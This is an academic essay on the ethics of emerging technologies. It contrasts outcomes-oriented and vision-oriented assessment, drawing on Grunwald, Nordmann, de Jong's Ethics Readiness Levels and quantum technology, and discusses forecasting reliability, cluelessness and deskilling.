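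Grunwald takes this further by proposing that we study how people describe a technology's future, rather than the consequences it might have. To hold people responsible for a technology's consequences, we need reliable knowledge of those consequences, or at least a plausible picture of them. For many new technologies we have neither, and any conclusion we draw from pure speculation will be arbitrary. But describing a technology's future is itself an action. Its author uses texts or pictures to achieve something, and affects other people now. We can ask whether the author acted responsibly even if we have no idea whether the described future will arrive. Grunwald quotes Horner, who similarly held that forecasters are accountable for their forecasts as other people are for their promises.

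Grunwald calls the older method "consequentialist", by which he means assessment based on forecasts of consequences. This is close to what de Jong calls outcomes-oriented ethics, and people can use it without accepting strict consequentialism.

Grunwald wants to extend consequentialist reasoning, not abandon it. He subtitled a 2020 article "Hermeneutic extension of consequentialist reasoning", and Mehnert and Grunwald describe their approach as a correction and extension of the classical one. In a recent interview, *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), he lists five kinds of knowledge that assessors need: hermeneutic knowledge, knowledge of how systems work, knowledge about the future, normative orientation, and knowledge of practical measures. Assessors also still have to study results, because he likes to think of them as mapmakers who show politicians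 several routes into the future, with the costs, benefits and conflicts to expect on each.

Assessors also help create the visions they study. Grunwald says in the same interview that merely choosing a topic can influence events, and gives the example of a German parliamentary study of power blackouts that had an impact before its results came out.

### Assessing a vision: pills for healthy minds

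Vision assessment is the best-known method of this kind. Ferrari (2013), in *From Nanoethics to the Normativity of Technological Visions*, summarises Grunwald's version in two steps. The assessor first breaks a vision down into the knowledge, uncertainties, ad hoc assumptions and values it contains, and works out how its creators combined them into one picture. The assessor then judges how valid or plausible each element is, and compares the whole picture with alternatives.

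Ferrari's example of a debate in need of this treatment is pharmaceutical cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs by healthy people to improve their thinking. Suppose an assessor starts with the claim that healthy people will soon take pills that make them much cleverer, so society must decide now whether to allow it. Taking it apart might give her something like this:

- **Knowledge:** Doctors prescribe stimulants to patients with attention disorders, and some healthy students take them to revise for exams.
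- **Uncertainties:** The drugs may only make people more alert, and nobody is sure what years of use would do to a healthy person.
- **Ad hoc assumptions:** A drug that helps patients will help healthy people as well, and most of them will want it.
- **Values:** A quicker mind is a better one, and it is normal for people to compete in this way.

The word "soon" connects these elements by presenting an open research question as an approaching event. In the second step, the assessor would notice that a benefit to patients is weak evidence of a benefit to healthy people. She might then compare the original picture with one in which tired employees take the pills to get through longer shifts. Even if this second picture is no more likely, it helps her see that the original author treated mental performance as something individuals lack and did not consider who might demand more of it from them.

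She can now identify decisions that people can already make. Ferrari mentions whether to spend money and researchers' time on looking for such substances, whether to change the regulation of clinical trials, and whether to reform parts of the health care system. The question about trials arises because regulators generally approve medicines for treating an illness, and the pill would be for healthy people. A government can decide these matters without knowing whether anyone will ever invent the pill. An ethicist who debated only whether a cleverer population would be happier could easily miss these decisions. The researcher Boris Quednow has called the whole argument a "phantom debate".

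The second step still involves some forecasting. De Jong accepts that anyone who examines a vision has to consider whether the technology is feasible and whether people would find it usable and desirable. But it is usually easier to show that a forecast lacks support than to make a better one. For example, an assessor can say that the evidence for clever pills is poor without predicting which drugs healthy people will take in 2050.

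The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to vision assessment for another reason. According to Ferrari, he thinks its practitioners share the promoters' belief that people today can shape the future, when they should question it. He proposes a "forensics of wishing", in which the analyst reads promises as evidence of what the people making them wish for, without trying to steer anything. By contrast, *Transformation through (re-)politicisation of socio-technical futures* describes a "transformative" vision assessment whose practitioners work with experts and stakeholders to change the visions, for example to take more account of sustainability and social inclusion. Between these positions, *Neurotechnology through the lens of users and as a novel field* recommends interpreting the hopes and fears in visions of human enhancement so that people can consider other images of the future and debate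 them democratically.

These aims differ a good deal. Nordmann's analyst could finish her work without anyone acting on it, but a transformative assessor who changed nobody's plans would have failed. The assessor therefore has to care about results, even though she studies visions.

### Does studying results make ethics narrower?

Besides recommending that ethicists also examine visions, Ferrari argues that a preoccupation with consequences had made the ethics of nanotechnology repetitive and shallow. Many ethicists had reduced it to a checklist of concerns borrowed from other technologies, or to a sophisticated form of risk-benefit analysis. Even when they discussed bigger subjects such as human enhancement, they tended to do so in terms of risks and benefits.

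Ferrari's political complaint is more serious. Ethicists often reason that a technology is coming, so they should study its effects as early as possible. By accepting that it is coming, they give up the option of refusing it and help justify whatever its promoters are already doing. But whether it comes depends partly on political decisions that people are making now. An ethicist advising the council on how to protect residents' privacy from home monitors might never ask why the council was buying monitors instead of paying for more visits.

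An outcomes-oriented ethicist can accept much of this criticism and reply that it describes bad practice. She can include refusal among the options. In the home monitor calculation, zero represented a world in which nobody had a monitor, and either design could have scored below zero. She can also add effects on power and human values to her list, as Palm and Hansson did. Her reply is weaker against the complaint about framing, because the promoter's story may keep her from thinking of some options, and she cannot add those to her list.

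Bacchini (2013), in *The Newness of Nanoethics and the Consequentialist Bias*, offers a different defence. He admits that risks have inappropriately monopolised the debate and that some interesting issues may have nothing to do with risk. But he finds it particularly difficult to take a non-consequentialist view of nanotechnology. People who reason from duties or rights presuppose that the consequences will fall within a known range, which nobody can do with nanotechnology. For instance, a manufacturer who feels bound by her promise to deliver a new material assumes that delivering it won't poison a city.

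This is a good reason for believers in rights and duties to consider results, especially if they accept that a right gives way beyond some threshold. Absolutists would find it less persuasive. The argument is also a problem for consequentialists, because an assessor who does not know the range of possible outcomes cannot calculate expected value. It has little force against vision assessment, because someone who asks whether a promise is honest, or who paid for it, is studying an action that has already taken place.

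### Ethics Readiness Levels

De Jong proposes using both approaches at different times. The proposal builds on Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale of technical maturity that NASA developed and the European Commission now uses in its research funding. De Jong adds a three-step scale of Ethics Readiness Levels (ERLs), which shows how detailed an ethical examination a technology can support.

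| TRL | State of the technology | ERL | Approach that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic and applied research, up to a proof of concept | Low | Mainly meaning-oriented, about the technology as a whole |
| 4–6 | Testing, validation and prototypes | Middle | Both, with more and more attention to the results of particular devices and uses |
| 7–9 | Demonstration in real conditions, a finished product, then sale | High | Mainly outcomes-oriented, in increasing detail |

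At TRL 1 to 3, nobody knows whether, when or in what form the technology will appear. Forecasting its effects therefore requires guessing both what the technology will be and what consequences it will have, but ethicists can already study the visions of it. At TRL 4 to 6, prototypes usually show that the technology works and suggest what people might do with it, so de Jong thinks ethicists can and must anticipate results. From TRL 7 onwards, the technology begins to affect people, and an ethicist who still mainly interpreted visions would neglect those effects.

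A high ERL does not mean that a technology is ethically acceptable. In an April 2025 preprint, de Jong explained that the phrase "ethics readiness" was chosen over "ethical readiness" to prevent this misunderstanding. The Dutch university Saxion uses an "Ethical Readiness Check" that does concern whether an innovation is ethically acceptable. According to Saxion's *Results of our research*, the check includes questions about whether the innovation serves a good purpose, whether it works, and how people might abuse it. For example, a nerve gas ready for production would have a high ERL but should fail Saxion's check.

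De Jong made the proposal more flexible before publishing it in October 2025. The published article describes the two approaches as points on a spectrum. It treats the link between technical maturity and ethics readiness as a rule of thumb, which ethicists may depart from if they justify doing so. De Jong also reclassified the method of Kiran and colleagues, who want ethicists to accompany a technology through its development. The preprint called the method outcomes-oriented, but the article calls it a hybrid because its users both anticipate effects and study how a technology acquires meaning.

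### Quantum computing, communication and sensing

Lasers, transistors and MRI scanners already depend on quantum effects. De Jong applies the scale to a second generation of quantum technologies, whose developers want to control those effects much more precisely. In 2025 de Jong placed quantum computing and quantum communication at TRL 1 to 3, because they had no scalable prototypes and nobody had conclusively confirmed that they were viable. Quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make very fine measurements, was somewhere between the middle and high levels.

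On this basis, ethicists should for now mostly study the visions behind quantum computing and communication. De Jong points out that a small group of wealthy governments and corporations is driving the work, and asks whose ideas they are following and who will eventually have access to the results. Ethicists should study the effects of quantum sensors now, since some are close to use. De Jong thinks ethicists have so far done almost the opposite, concentrating on the effects of computing and communication and relatively neglecting sensing.

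Two other papers from 2025 support parts of this diagnosis. Shelley-Egan and De Jong report that governments and companies have largely kept the discussion of quantum technology and society to themselves, and that campaigning groups and the public have been less involved than they were with nanotechnology. In *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies*, Schmidt, Artaud and colleagues (2025) complain that the field relies too much on promises and hype, and that calling quantum theory "magic" makes it harder for the public to understand. They also say that the first quantum sensors are ready for the market. But de Jong co-authored both papers, so neither is an independent test of the ERL scale. The later published version of the Schmidt and Artaud paper adds that areas of quantum technology differ in their time horizons, users and risks as well as in maturity, and an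 ethicist might reasonably want to consider all four.

De Jong makes an exception for code-breaking by large quantum computers, where the harm could be severe enough to justify studying results at a low technology readiness level (TRL). This exception applies only if expectations about the technology and its consequences are realistic and well supported.

The encryption case meets this condition unusually well. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a sufficiently large quantum computer would break the codes, so the main uncertainty is whether and when engineers can build one. Waiting is also risky, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them.

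A harder case is "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that some people in the nanotechnology debate feared would escape human control. If only the size of the harm mattered, grey goo would have deserved early study at least as much as code-breaking. De Jong can exclude it as unrealistic, but an ethicist would then have to judge forecasts at the stage when de Jong thinks they are least reliable. Promoters, most of whom promise enormous benefits, may also ask why such benefits should not justify the same exception as enormous harms. De Jong leaves the exact conditions for the exception to further research.

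### What technical maturity leaves out

De Jong defines an emerging technology as one at TRL 1 to 6. Outcomes-oriented ethics becomes useful in the upper half of this range but is fully useful only at TRL 7 to 9, when the technology is no longer emerging by this definition. This delay matters because developers have a finished product by TRL 8, and changing it may be as expensive as changing the processor in the home monitor.

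The middle levels therefore matter most for design, because the ethicist knows something by then and the engineers can still act on it. De Jong recommends using both approaches there and thinks hybrid methods may be especially suitable, but does not discuss them further. So the proposal is least specific about the stage where ethicists can probably contribute most.

Ethicists who postpone the study of results also give up some influence at TRL 1 to 3. A good critique of a vision may still change which projects a government funds, but it offers little technical guidance. It might persuade a funder to consult older people before paying for research on home monitors, yet it would hardly help an engineer decide how much processing power to plan for.

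The scale measures how mature a technology is, which can differ from how much people know about its effects. People could foresee nuclear waste early on, but nobody had foreseen smog even when cars were on sale, at TRL 9. De Jong claims only that ethics readiness typically follows technical readiness, so these two exceptions do not refute the claim. Still, the car suggests that indirect effects, which depend on what millions of people do with a product, can remain unknown long after the product reaches the top of the scale.

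An enabling technology such as nanotechnology may not have a single level. Shops were selling sun creams that contained nanoparticles while Drexler's machines were still only an idea. Ferrari observes that people often discussed the risks of nanomaterials together with distant goals such as human enhancement, and the ERL scale would at least have given them a reason to separate the two.

De Jong addresses this problem by rating computing, communication and sensing separately. Even these categories are broad: companies already sell equipment for quantum key distribution, a way of sharing secret keys, although de Jong places quantum communication as a whole at TRL 1 to 3. Rating each product separately would show ethicists which results to study first, but people usually attach their visions to the whole field. A government may fund "quantum" because it has heard that quantum computers will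 be used to discover new medicines, then spend part of the money on sensors for its submarines. An ethicist who assessed only the sensors, at their own TRL, would not find out how the public came to pay for them.

### Do visions matter apart from what they bring about?

If a vision is worth examining because it attracts money and shapes debate, it is worth examining for its consequences. Grunwald concedes that judging people's responsibility for the meanings they give to a technology falls within consequentialism, because we judge the consequences of spreading those meanings. He also admits that writers such as Drexler, or the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned of nanotechnology's dangers in 2000, could not fully foresee the effects of their words. He wonders whether the Collingridge dilemma has gone away or only moved elsewhere.

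The problem has probably shrunk as well as moved. A promise has effects sooner than a technology does, and an ethicist can check many of them. A few years after the grant application for the home monitor, she could look up who received money, which rival proposals lost, and whether the ministry had copied the applicant's phrases into its own strategy. She would still find it hard to prove that the promise caused any of this.

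Some objections to a vision do not depend on its effects. An applicant who knowingly exaggerates deceives the funder, even if the money is well spent. People who had no say in what quantum computers are for may resent that, even if the computers serve them well. Like the two ethicists at the nanoparticle factory, a strict consequentialist and a believer in rights could ask the same questions about the grant application, but they would disagree if they discovered that the applicant had lied and that everyone had gained from the lie.

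## Can the results of a new technology be foreseen well enough?

The usual objection to outcomes-oriented ethics is that nobody knows enough to forecast the results of a new technology. This applies both to the applicant who promised that a home monitor would keep frail people safe and to an ethicist who warns that the neighbours will stop checking on them. If the objection is right, ethicists who study a new technology's results early will often spend their time on outcomes that never happen.

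### How "might" becomes "will"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, gave this objection its best-known form. He was criticising ethicists who debated what would follow if nanotechnology let people live for ever or connect their brains to machines, and he called their work speculative ethics. One of his examples comes from debates about research on ageing:

1. Scientists may one day be able to stop people ageing.
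2. If they could, refusing someone the treatment might amount to murder.
3. Therefore, anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

Nordmann does not dispute the first two statements. The third drops the "if", but it follows only if the treatment is really on its way, which nobody has shown.

He objects that speculative ethicists begin with a mere possibility, often one supported only by the fact that no law of nature rules it out, and then treat it as a fact when they discuss how society should respond. Because ethical attention is scarce, spending it on such possibilities leads them to neglect technologies that are already changing people's lives. While ethicists worried about machines that read thoughts, for example, doctors were using electrodes implanted deep in the brain to relieve tremors and severe depression. Switching these devices on or off can quickly change a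 patient's mood.

Nordmann accepts some forecasts but objects to ethicists who don't check them first. He contrasts speculative ethics with the debate on global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann's claim that ethicists neglect the present is empirical, and he supports it with examples. The tissue engineering literature does not fit his description, since few of the papers that de Vries and colleagues reviewed raised questions about the distant future. Nanotechnology may have been an unusual case. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* points out that when bioethics began in the 1960s, its subjects had long existed, whereas the founders of nanoethics had few products to examine. The third step also assumes that the total amount of attention is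 fixed, but some people drawn to nanotechnology by its wilder promises might otherwise have ignored it.

### Being responsible without being able to predict

Alexei Grinbaum and Christopher Groves raised a different difficulty in 2013. We normally hold people responsible for results they could have foreseen. By this standard, innovators bear less responsibility the more novel their work is, because they can foresee less of what will follow from it. Grinbaum and Groves therefore thought responsibility for innovation needed another basis. They compared innovators with parents, who cannot predict what a child will do but must keep caring for it and respond to what happens. They also drew on Hannah Arendt's idea that people can share political responsibility for something they did not do, because they belong to the group that did it. In this sense, a physicist might share responsibility for what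 others build with quantum theory.

This explains why a company cannot excuse itself by saying its product was too new for anyone to know the risks. Forecasting is still necessary, though. A parent who puts a gate across the stairs has foreseen a fall, and a company that promises to respond to trouble has to decide what to watch for and how much money to reserve.

In a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argued that people can prepare for the future without trying to know it. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and new drivers learn to expect a child to run after a ball. Both are preparing for accidents that can happen in the world as it is, because similar ones have happened before. Nordmann thinks that looking too hard at possible futures can even make people worse at preparing. Policymakers and technology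 assessors expected the latest scientific advances to determine how we get our energy, so they overlooked fracking, which was not a new idea.

Fracking may support the opposite conclusion. The assessors' forecast was bad because it left out existing technology, which a better forecast would have included. Preparing from precedent also works best where precedents exist. The early warning about nanoparticles relied on the precedent of asbestos, but it is less clear what experience Edwardian motorists could have used to foresee smog or out-of-town shopping.

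### Why an unlikely future may still deserve study

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists should focus on how much good they can do, and that the question of speculation distracts from this. She argued that a sufficiently terrible outcome may be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely, and that a rule against considering such outcomes would leave scientists without guidance when they most need it.

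An example with invented figures shows both the force and the limits of this reply. Suppose an ethicist has a month to study one of two technologies. The first is certain to harm 500 people. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming a million, an expected harm to 1,000 people, so it looks like the more important subject. But if a month's work would prevent half of the harm from the first and only 1 per cent of the harm from the second, she would spare 250 people by studying the first and an expected 10 by studying the second.

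Roache and Nordmann could both accept this calculation, since Nordmann's remark about scarce attention also concerns how to use it well. They would probably disagree about the figure of 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected harm falls to a single person. Grunwald explains in an older paper, *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, why such figures are hard to defend. An estimate of a forecast's reliability is itself a forecast, so its reliability can also be questioned, and so on without end.

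In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) conceded that speculation is a necessary part of ethics, because philosophers have always used invented cases to think about right and wrong. But they still thought it drew too much attention away from other subjects, such as the remote monitoring of patients, which few nanoethicists had discussed even though it was likely to change relations between patients, doctors and hospitals. They asked for less speculation and for "reality checks" on the promises that ethicists start from.

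Nordmann later used the same distinction against Roache, who had counted thought experiments as speculative ethics. A philosopher who asks whether we would want to live forever knows the case is imaginary. Nordmann objects only when someone presents the imaginary case as a future we must prepare for. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation on the similarly modest grounds that it can bring out values, ways of framing an issue, and questions that people would otherwise miss.

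Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology if those who engage in it make clear what kind of knowledge they are claiming. But he calls this work explorative philosophy and denies that it can ever count as applied ethics. Someone who explores a world without ageing may learn what people value about growing old, but she shouldn't tell a ministry whether to license a drug. This separation is sensible but hard to maintain outside academia, because a minister who reads a vivid account of an ageless society may take it as a forecast, whatever its author calls it.

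### Testing a promise: the fertility chip

Nordmann and Rip did not explain in much detail how to carry out a reality check. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) tried to provide methods for doing so. They argue that a typical promise about a technology contains three claims that need separate tests: that it will work, that people will use it as intended, and that its effects will be good.

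Their example is a chip for testing male fertility, which researchers at the University of Twente were developing. Sperm cells flow through a channel under a pair of electrodes, and the chip counts them by detecting the brief change in electrical resistance that each one causes. According to the publicity, men could do the test in private at home, and it would be more reliable and cheaper than the laboratory tests of the time, which often had to be repeated several times.

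To test whether a technology will work, Lucivero and colleagues advise the ethicist to ask who is making the promise, to whom, and what they hope to gain. They then advise her to visit the laboratory and read the technical papers, because researchers discuss their doubts more openly with one another than with journalists. The researchers did not expect the chip to be accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests, or to give a usable result from one measurement. The chip could count sperm but could not yet show how well they moved or whether they had a normal shape, both of which affect fertility.

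To test whether people will use the chip as intended, the ethicist writes out the developers' "script" for its use. This covers where a man gets the chip, how many times he must use it, and what the gynaecologist does when he brings it in. She shows this script to gynaecologists, nurses, laboratory staff and patients, who can say where it conflicts with how they work. They may find that hospitals would have to reorganise their testing, or that the chip has a better use elsewhere, such as checking the fertility of bulls before a sale.

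The claim that the effects will be good has to be examined differently. The publicity presented privacy and convenience as desirable without argument, and few people would object to either. But the chip would show only that the test had worked, and the gynaecologist would give the man his result. A patient might see privacy as a reason to read the result himself, while his doctor might feel responsible for checking it first. The ethicist can look for such conflicts by interviewing the people involved and considering which arguments from earlier debates are likely to return, such as the complaint that the chip turns another part of ordinary life into a medical matter.

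Lucivero and colleagues think promoters usually speculate too much about what a technology will do and too little about how it will change people's morals. Promoters assume people will judge the technology by today's values, although it may change those values, as the contraceptive pill did. Nordmann draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He considers it paternalistic to use our values to judge a society that a technology has transformed, because its people will have changed too. An ethicist can respect that worry by describing how values might change without saying which values are right, but she can then give less advice.

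These tools are good at exposing weak promises but less good at showing that a forecast is true, because Lucivero and colleagues define a plausible claim as one that a particular audience finds credible, and several audiences may all believe the same mistake. Consulting more people with different kinds of knowledge, as Lucivero and colleagues recommend, makes a shared mistake less likely but cannot rule it out.

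### The results that nobody can foresee

With enough work, an assessor might have learned most of what she needed to know about the fertility chip. But such work can't reveal most of the eventual effects of any act. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman in what is now southern Germany. Sparing her seems right, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler.

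Ordinary acts can have effects of this kind too. If a home monitor prevents a fall, a son who would have driven to the hospital stays at home. He and his wife may then conceive on a different day and have a different child, whose descendants will affect the world for centuries. The unknown effects of an act may be far larger than the known ones, so we seem to have no idea whether its overall result is good, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

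Strict consequentialists who judge acts by their actual outcomes must accept that nobody will ever know which acts were right. Those who judge acts by expected value have a better answer. When the bandit made his choice, the woman's descendants were no more likely to include a tyrant than someone who would stop one. If he had no reason to expect either choice to have better distant effects, those effects cancel out, and he can base his decision on the effects he does know about.

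Hilary Greaves defended a similar answer in 2016, but only for what she called simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are serious reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that distributes mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also affect the size of the population for generations, and there are respectable arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

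New technologies often create this kind of uncertainty. In the earlier calculation for the home monitor, processing the video on the device scored six points higher than storing it on a server. Processing it on the device might also hold back a trade in footage of people's homes, or it might make cameras in kitchens seem harmless, so that people accept many more of them. If these long-run effects could be worth anything from −50 to +50 on the same scale, the six-point lead gives little reason to prefer the device. An assessor who entered these effects as zero, the middle of the range, would have no better reason for zero than for −10.

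This problem is most serious for strict consequentialists, because they judge only by results. An outcomes-oriented ethicist who also believes in rights can object that the company films visitors without asking them, and her objection holds whatever happens in 2300. But she still needs to foresee results to choose between designs that violate nobody's rights and, if she believes in a threshold, to know whether it has been reached. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that people who think causing harm is worse than failing to help have a further problem. Almost anything we do will eventually lead to some deaths and prevent others. If the deaths we cause matter more than the deaths we prevent, we seem to have a reason to do as little as possible. Believers in constraints need to explain why such remote deaths do not count as harm that we do.

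Nearly everyone limits an assessment to the results they can foresee. This is principled when deciding whom to blame, since it would be unfair to blame a company for something nobody could have known, and in cases of simple cluelessness, where the unknown effects cancel out. In complex cases it is mostly convenient, since the assessor has reasons to expect large effects but leaves them out because she cannot measure them.

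An assessor can judge uncertain effects less arbitrarily by applying the same rule to harms and benefits. A developer who dismisses a decline in neighbourly visits as too uncertain should not then appeal to the unforeseen benefits that new inventions always seem to bring. The assessor can also favour designs that people can change later, though she still needs some idea of what may go wrong.

### How well forecasters have done

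Grunwald suggests judging forecasts by the reasons behind them, since nobody can know their reliability in advance. A fortune-teller may sometimes be right, but gives no reasons that other people can examine. He also distinguishes effects that follow from a technology's design from those that depend on circumstances. Anyone who reads the plans for the server version of the monitor can tell that video will leave the house, and engineers can confirm it in a laboratory. Whether insurers will ask for the video depends on what insurers, residents and legislators decide. Grunwald thinks no reliable laws predict such decisions, because people learn and change their behavior.

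He presumes that well-founded forecasts are usually more accurate than unfounded ones, a claim that can be checked. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research institute, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright assessed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, and Albright attributed the higher accuracy in these fields to steady trends in the cost and power of the underlying components.

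Forecasters who follow a steady trend can therefore do well, even over thirty years. But Kahn and Wiener had called all 100 innovations very likely, so they were much too confident overall. They were also mainly predicting whether something would exist, which is normally easier than predicting what people will do with it. Floridi and Strait mention in *Ethical Foresight Analysis* (2020) that early promoters of the telephone expected its main use to be broadcasting music.

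One of Nordmann's examples is a forecast whose date has now passed. According to the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, paralysed patients could transmit 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, compared with 2 bits in 2002. At a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann used this to show how readily people extend a trend. The trend consisted of two measurements and can be extended in very different ways. If the speed kept rising by 38 bits every four years, patients would manage about 22 letters a minute in 2020, but if it kept multiplying by 20 over the same interval, they would manage about 179,000.

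The forecast was too early but not absurd. Patients could not communicate at the speed of speech in 2020, but in 2021 researchers reported that a paralysed man had produced 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting, and in 2023 two teams reported 62 and 78 words a minute from people attempting to speak. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. Nordmann was right that these devices do not read thoughts, since they pick up the brain's signals for moving the hand or mouth, but he was less right to treat fast communication as a remote prospect. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for urging people in 2006 to consider that machines might match human intelligence within fifty years. Bostrom's advice now looks good because AI has advanced so far since then.

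A few cases cannot show how often forecasts succeed, and both sides can choose the ones that suit them. Ethical forecasts are also harder to score than technical ones. As Grunwald notes, a forecast can influence what it predicts. If an ethicist warns that councils will cut visits, and they protect the budget because of the warning, her forecast will look false even though it helped prevent the cuts. And no one can observe what would have happened if the company had chosen the other design.

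### Methods for looking ahead

Floridi and Strait reviewed six families of methods for foreseeing ethical issues. Three are Palm and Hansson's checklist, ETICA's survey of texts and Brey's anticipatory ethics. The other three deal with uncertainty in different ways.

Some methods combine many people's judgements into one forecast. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously and separately. A facilitator looks for points of agreement, sends out new questions, and repeats the process until only the most likely outcomes remain. In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen, and the price shows how likely they collectively think it is. Google and Microsoft have used such markets to predict when products would be ready, but Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using one to predict the ethical effects of a technology. Pooling judgements helps only if the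 participants understand the technology, but companies are reluctant to explain an unfinished product to outsiders.

Technology assessment has several forms. In one, constructive technology assessment, citizens and other affected people help develop a technology from the beginning, because the assessors do not believe that anyone can know its social effects in advance. This gives more people a say, but it is slow and makes it hard to keep a product secret. Floridi and Strait think this method is better at building ethical principles into products than at foreseeing problems.

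Writers of techno-ethical scenarios look furthest ahead. They describe the current moral debate, work out which controversies a technology will probably cause, and judge how people might resolve them. In such a scenario, self-driving cars might first change how planners lay out cities. Insurers and legislators might then change the rules on accidents, and eventually people might think differently about who is to blame for negligence. Because the writers rely on past debates, they may miss problems that have no precedent.

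According to Floridi and Strait, successful methods are more reliable for small, local moral changes than for changes in institutions or abstract principles, because small changes involve fewer unknown factors. This is plausible, but they give no success rates for any of the six methods. They also report that design teams usually need a finished prototype before they can start using Brey's method, and by then they have already made some of the decisions it was meant to inform.

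### Experiments with technologies that do not exist

All these methods rely mainly on what people say will happen. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes observing how people behave instead. The experimenter simulates a future technology, randomly assigns participants to different versions of it, and measures what they do. The simulation may be a written description, a mock-up of an app, virtual reality, or a robot controlled by a hidden person.

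The main example Rahwan and colleagues give is their own research on driverless cars. In surveys, people said that a car facing an unavoidable crash should save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred a car that would protect its passengers. The Moral Machine, a later online experiment, collected over 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare. In other experiments, people playing repeated games cooperated less with software agents that treated them well than with humans, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Rahwan and colleagues observe that such studies may have seemed highly speculative only a few years before systems like ChatGPT made the subject part of everyday life.

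They identify three ways an experiment can mislead. Participants may be bad at imagining how they would feel and act. The real technology may turn out differently from the simulation, as happened with surveys in the early 2000s that asked how people felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds. Society may also change before the technology arrives, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

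More realistic simulations help only with the first problem. For the other two, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that have at least reached a small-scale prototype. De Jong thinks ethicists can begin to anticipate results at roughly the same stage. Rahwan and colleagues would also limit experiments to effects that appear quickly and are moderate in size. For example, an experiment could test whether people would accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but not how a generation of such choices would affect people born with the traits parents reject.

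This is prudent, but it excludes most of the indirect effects on society, which are the hardest to foresee and often the hardest to reverse. An afternoon's experiment could show whether people feel less need to telephone a relative who has a home monitor, but not whether people in a town would lose the habit of visiting once monitors were common there.

Even with a realistic simulation, an experimenter may ask the wrong question. In October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The cause was an error in interpreting what had happened, not a choice about whom to sacrifice. The Moral Machine could show what people wanted from a car that interpreted its situation correctly, but it did not address this kind of failure. Rahwan and colleagues say that their work has informed policy,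 but that does not show that it predicted behaviour. They also warn that precise-looking numbers could give policymakers false confidence.

### What would settle the matter

To measure how well ethicists foresee results, researchers would need them to publish forecasts with dates and probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that at least a quarter of councils will cut visits to people with monitors within five years. Researchers could later check whether about 70 per cent of the forecasts given that probability came true, and whether the ethicists did better than someone who only looked at what had happened with similar technologies. When councils act on a warning, researchers could compare them with similar councils that did not.

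ETICA's researchers chose technologies that they expected to be in common use by 2030 and recorded hundreds of ethical concerns about them. In 2030, anyone could test these forecasts by checking how many of the technologies had arrived, which concerns had proved justified, and which serious problems were missing from the list. The test would be rough because the concerns had no probabilities attached, but it would cover far more cases than the few that each side now cites.

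A funder needs forecasts that are timely as well as accurate, since a correct forecast is of little use if it arrives too late to affect the design. A research council could randomly assign its early projects to receive an ethical assessment either at the start or at the prototype stage, then compare what the developers changed and how much the changes cost them. Such a trial would test Nordmann's claim about wasted attention more directly than exchanging more examples.

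None of this would solve the problem of cluelessness. A good forecasting record over five or twenty years would give us some reason to trust forecasts over similar periods, but almost no information about effects three centuries away. Strict consequentialists would still need an argument for leaving those effects out, or a way to choose when they cannot leave them out.

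## Deskilling: is the loss of a skill bad only for its results?

An assessment can omit an effect that everyone could have foreseen. An assessor comparing two home monitors would probably record falls but not the declining skills of carers who visit less often. This decline is an example of deskilling, the loss of human skills through reliance on a technology, which de Jong counts among the indirect effects. Some people think losing a skill is bad only if someone is later worse off without it, while others think certain skills are part of living well.

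### Why assessors overlook soft impacts

Swierstra (2015) explains such omissions by distinguishing hard from soft impacts. An impact is hard if it is measurable, almost everyone agrees that it is harmful, and the technology directly causes it. A chemical plant that poisons a river has a hard impact. Soft impacts are difficult to measure, people dispute whether they are harms, and users help produce them.

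Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, gives an example of a soft impact that is also an early complaint about deskilling. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that the alphabet will make people's skill at remembering unnecessary. Nobody could have said how much memory the Greeks lost, or whether books left them worse off. It would also have been hard to decide whether to blame the alphabet or the people who stopped learning poems by heart.

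Governments and companies have a practical reason to focus on hard impacts. When a harm is measurable, undisputed and directly caused by a product, they know whom to hold accountable. Swierstra calls soft impacts "orphan impacts" because no one is accountable for them. Like views about the good life, soft impacts tend to be treated as private matters, although someone who dislikes how the internet has changed friendship can hardly choose to live without it.

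Hard impacts also suit policymakers' preference for consequentialist arguments, because once everyone agrees that an effect is bad, the remaining questions are mostly factual. With a soft impact, an assessor must first decide whether the change is bad. A strict consequentialist has no reason in principle to ignore soft impacts, since the theory counts all results. Assessments leave them out because of how institutions work, and an outcomes-oriented ethicist could include them.

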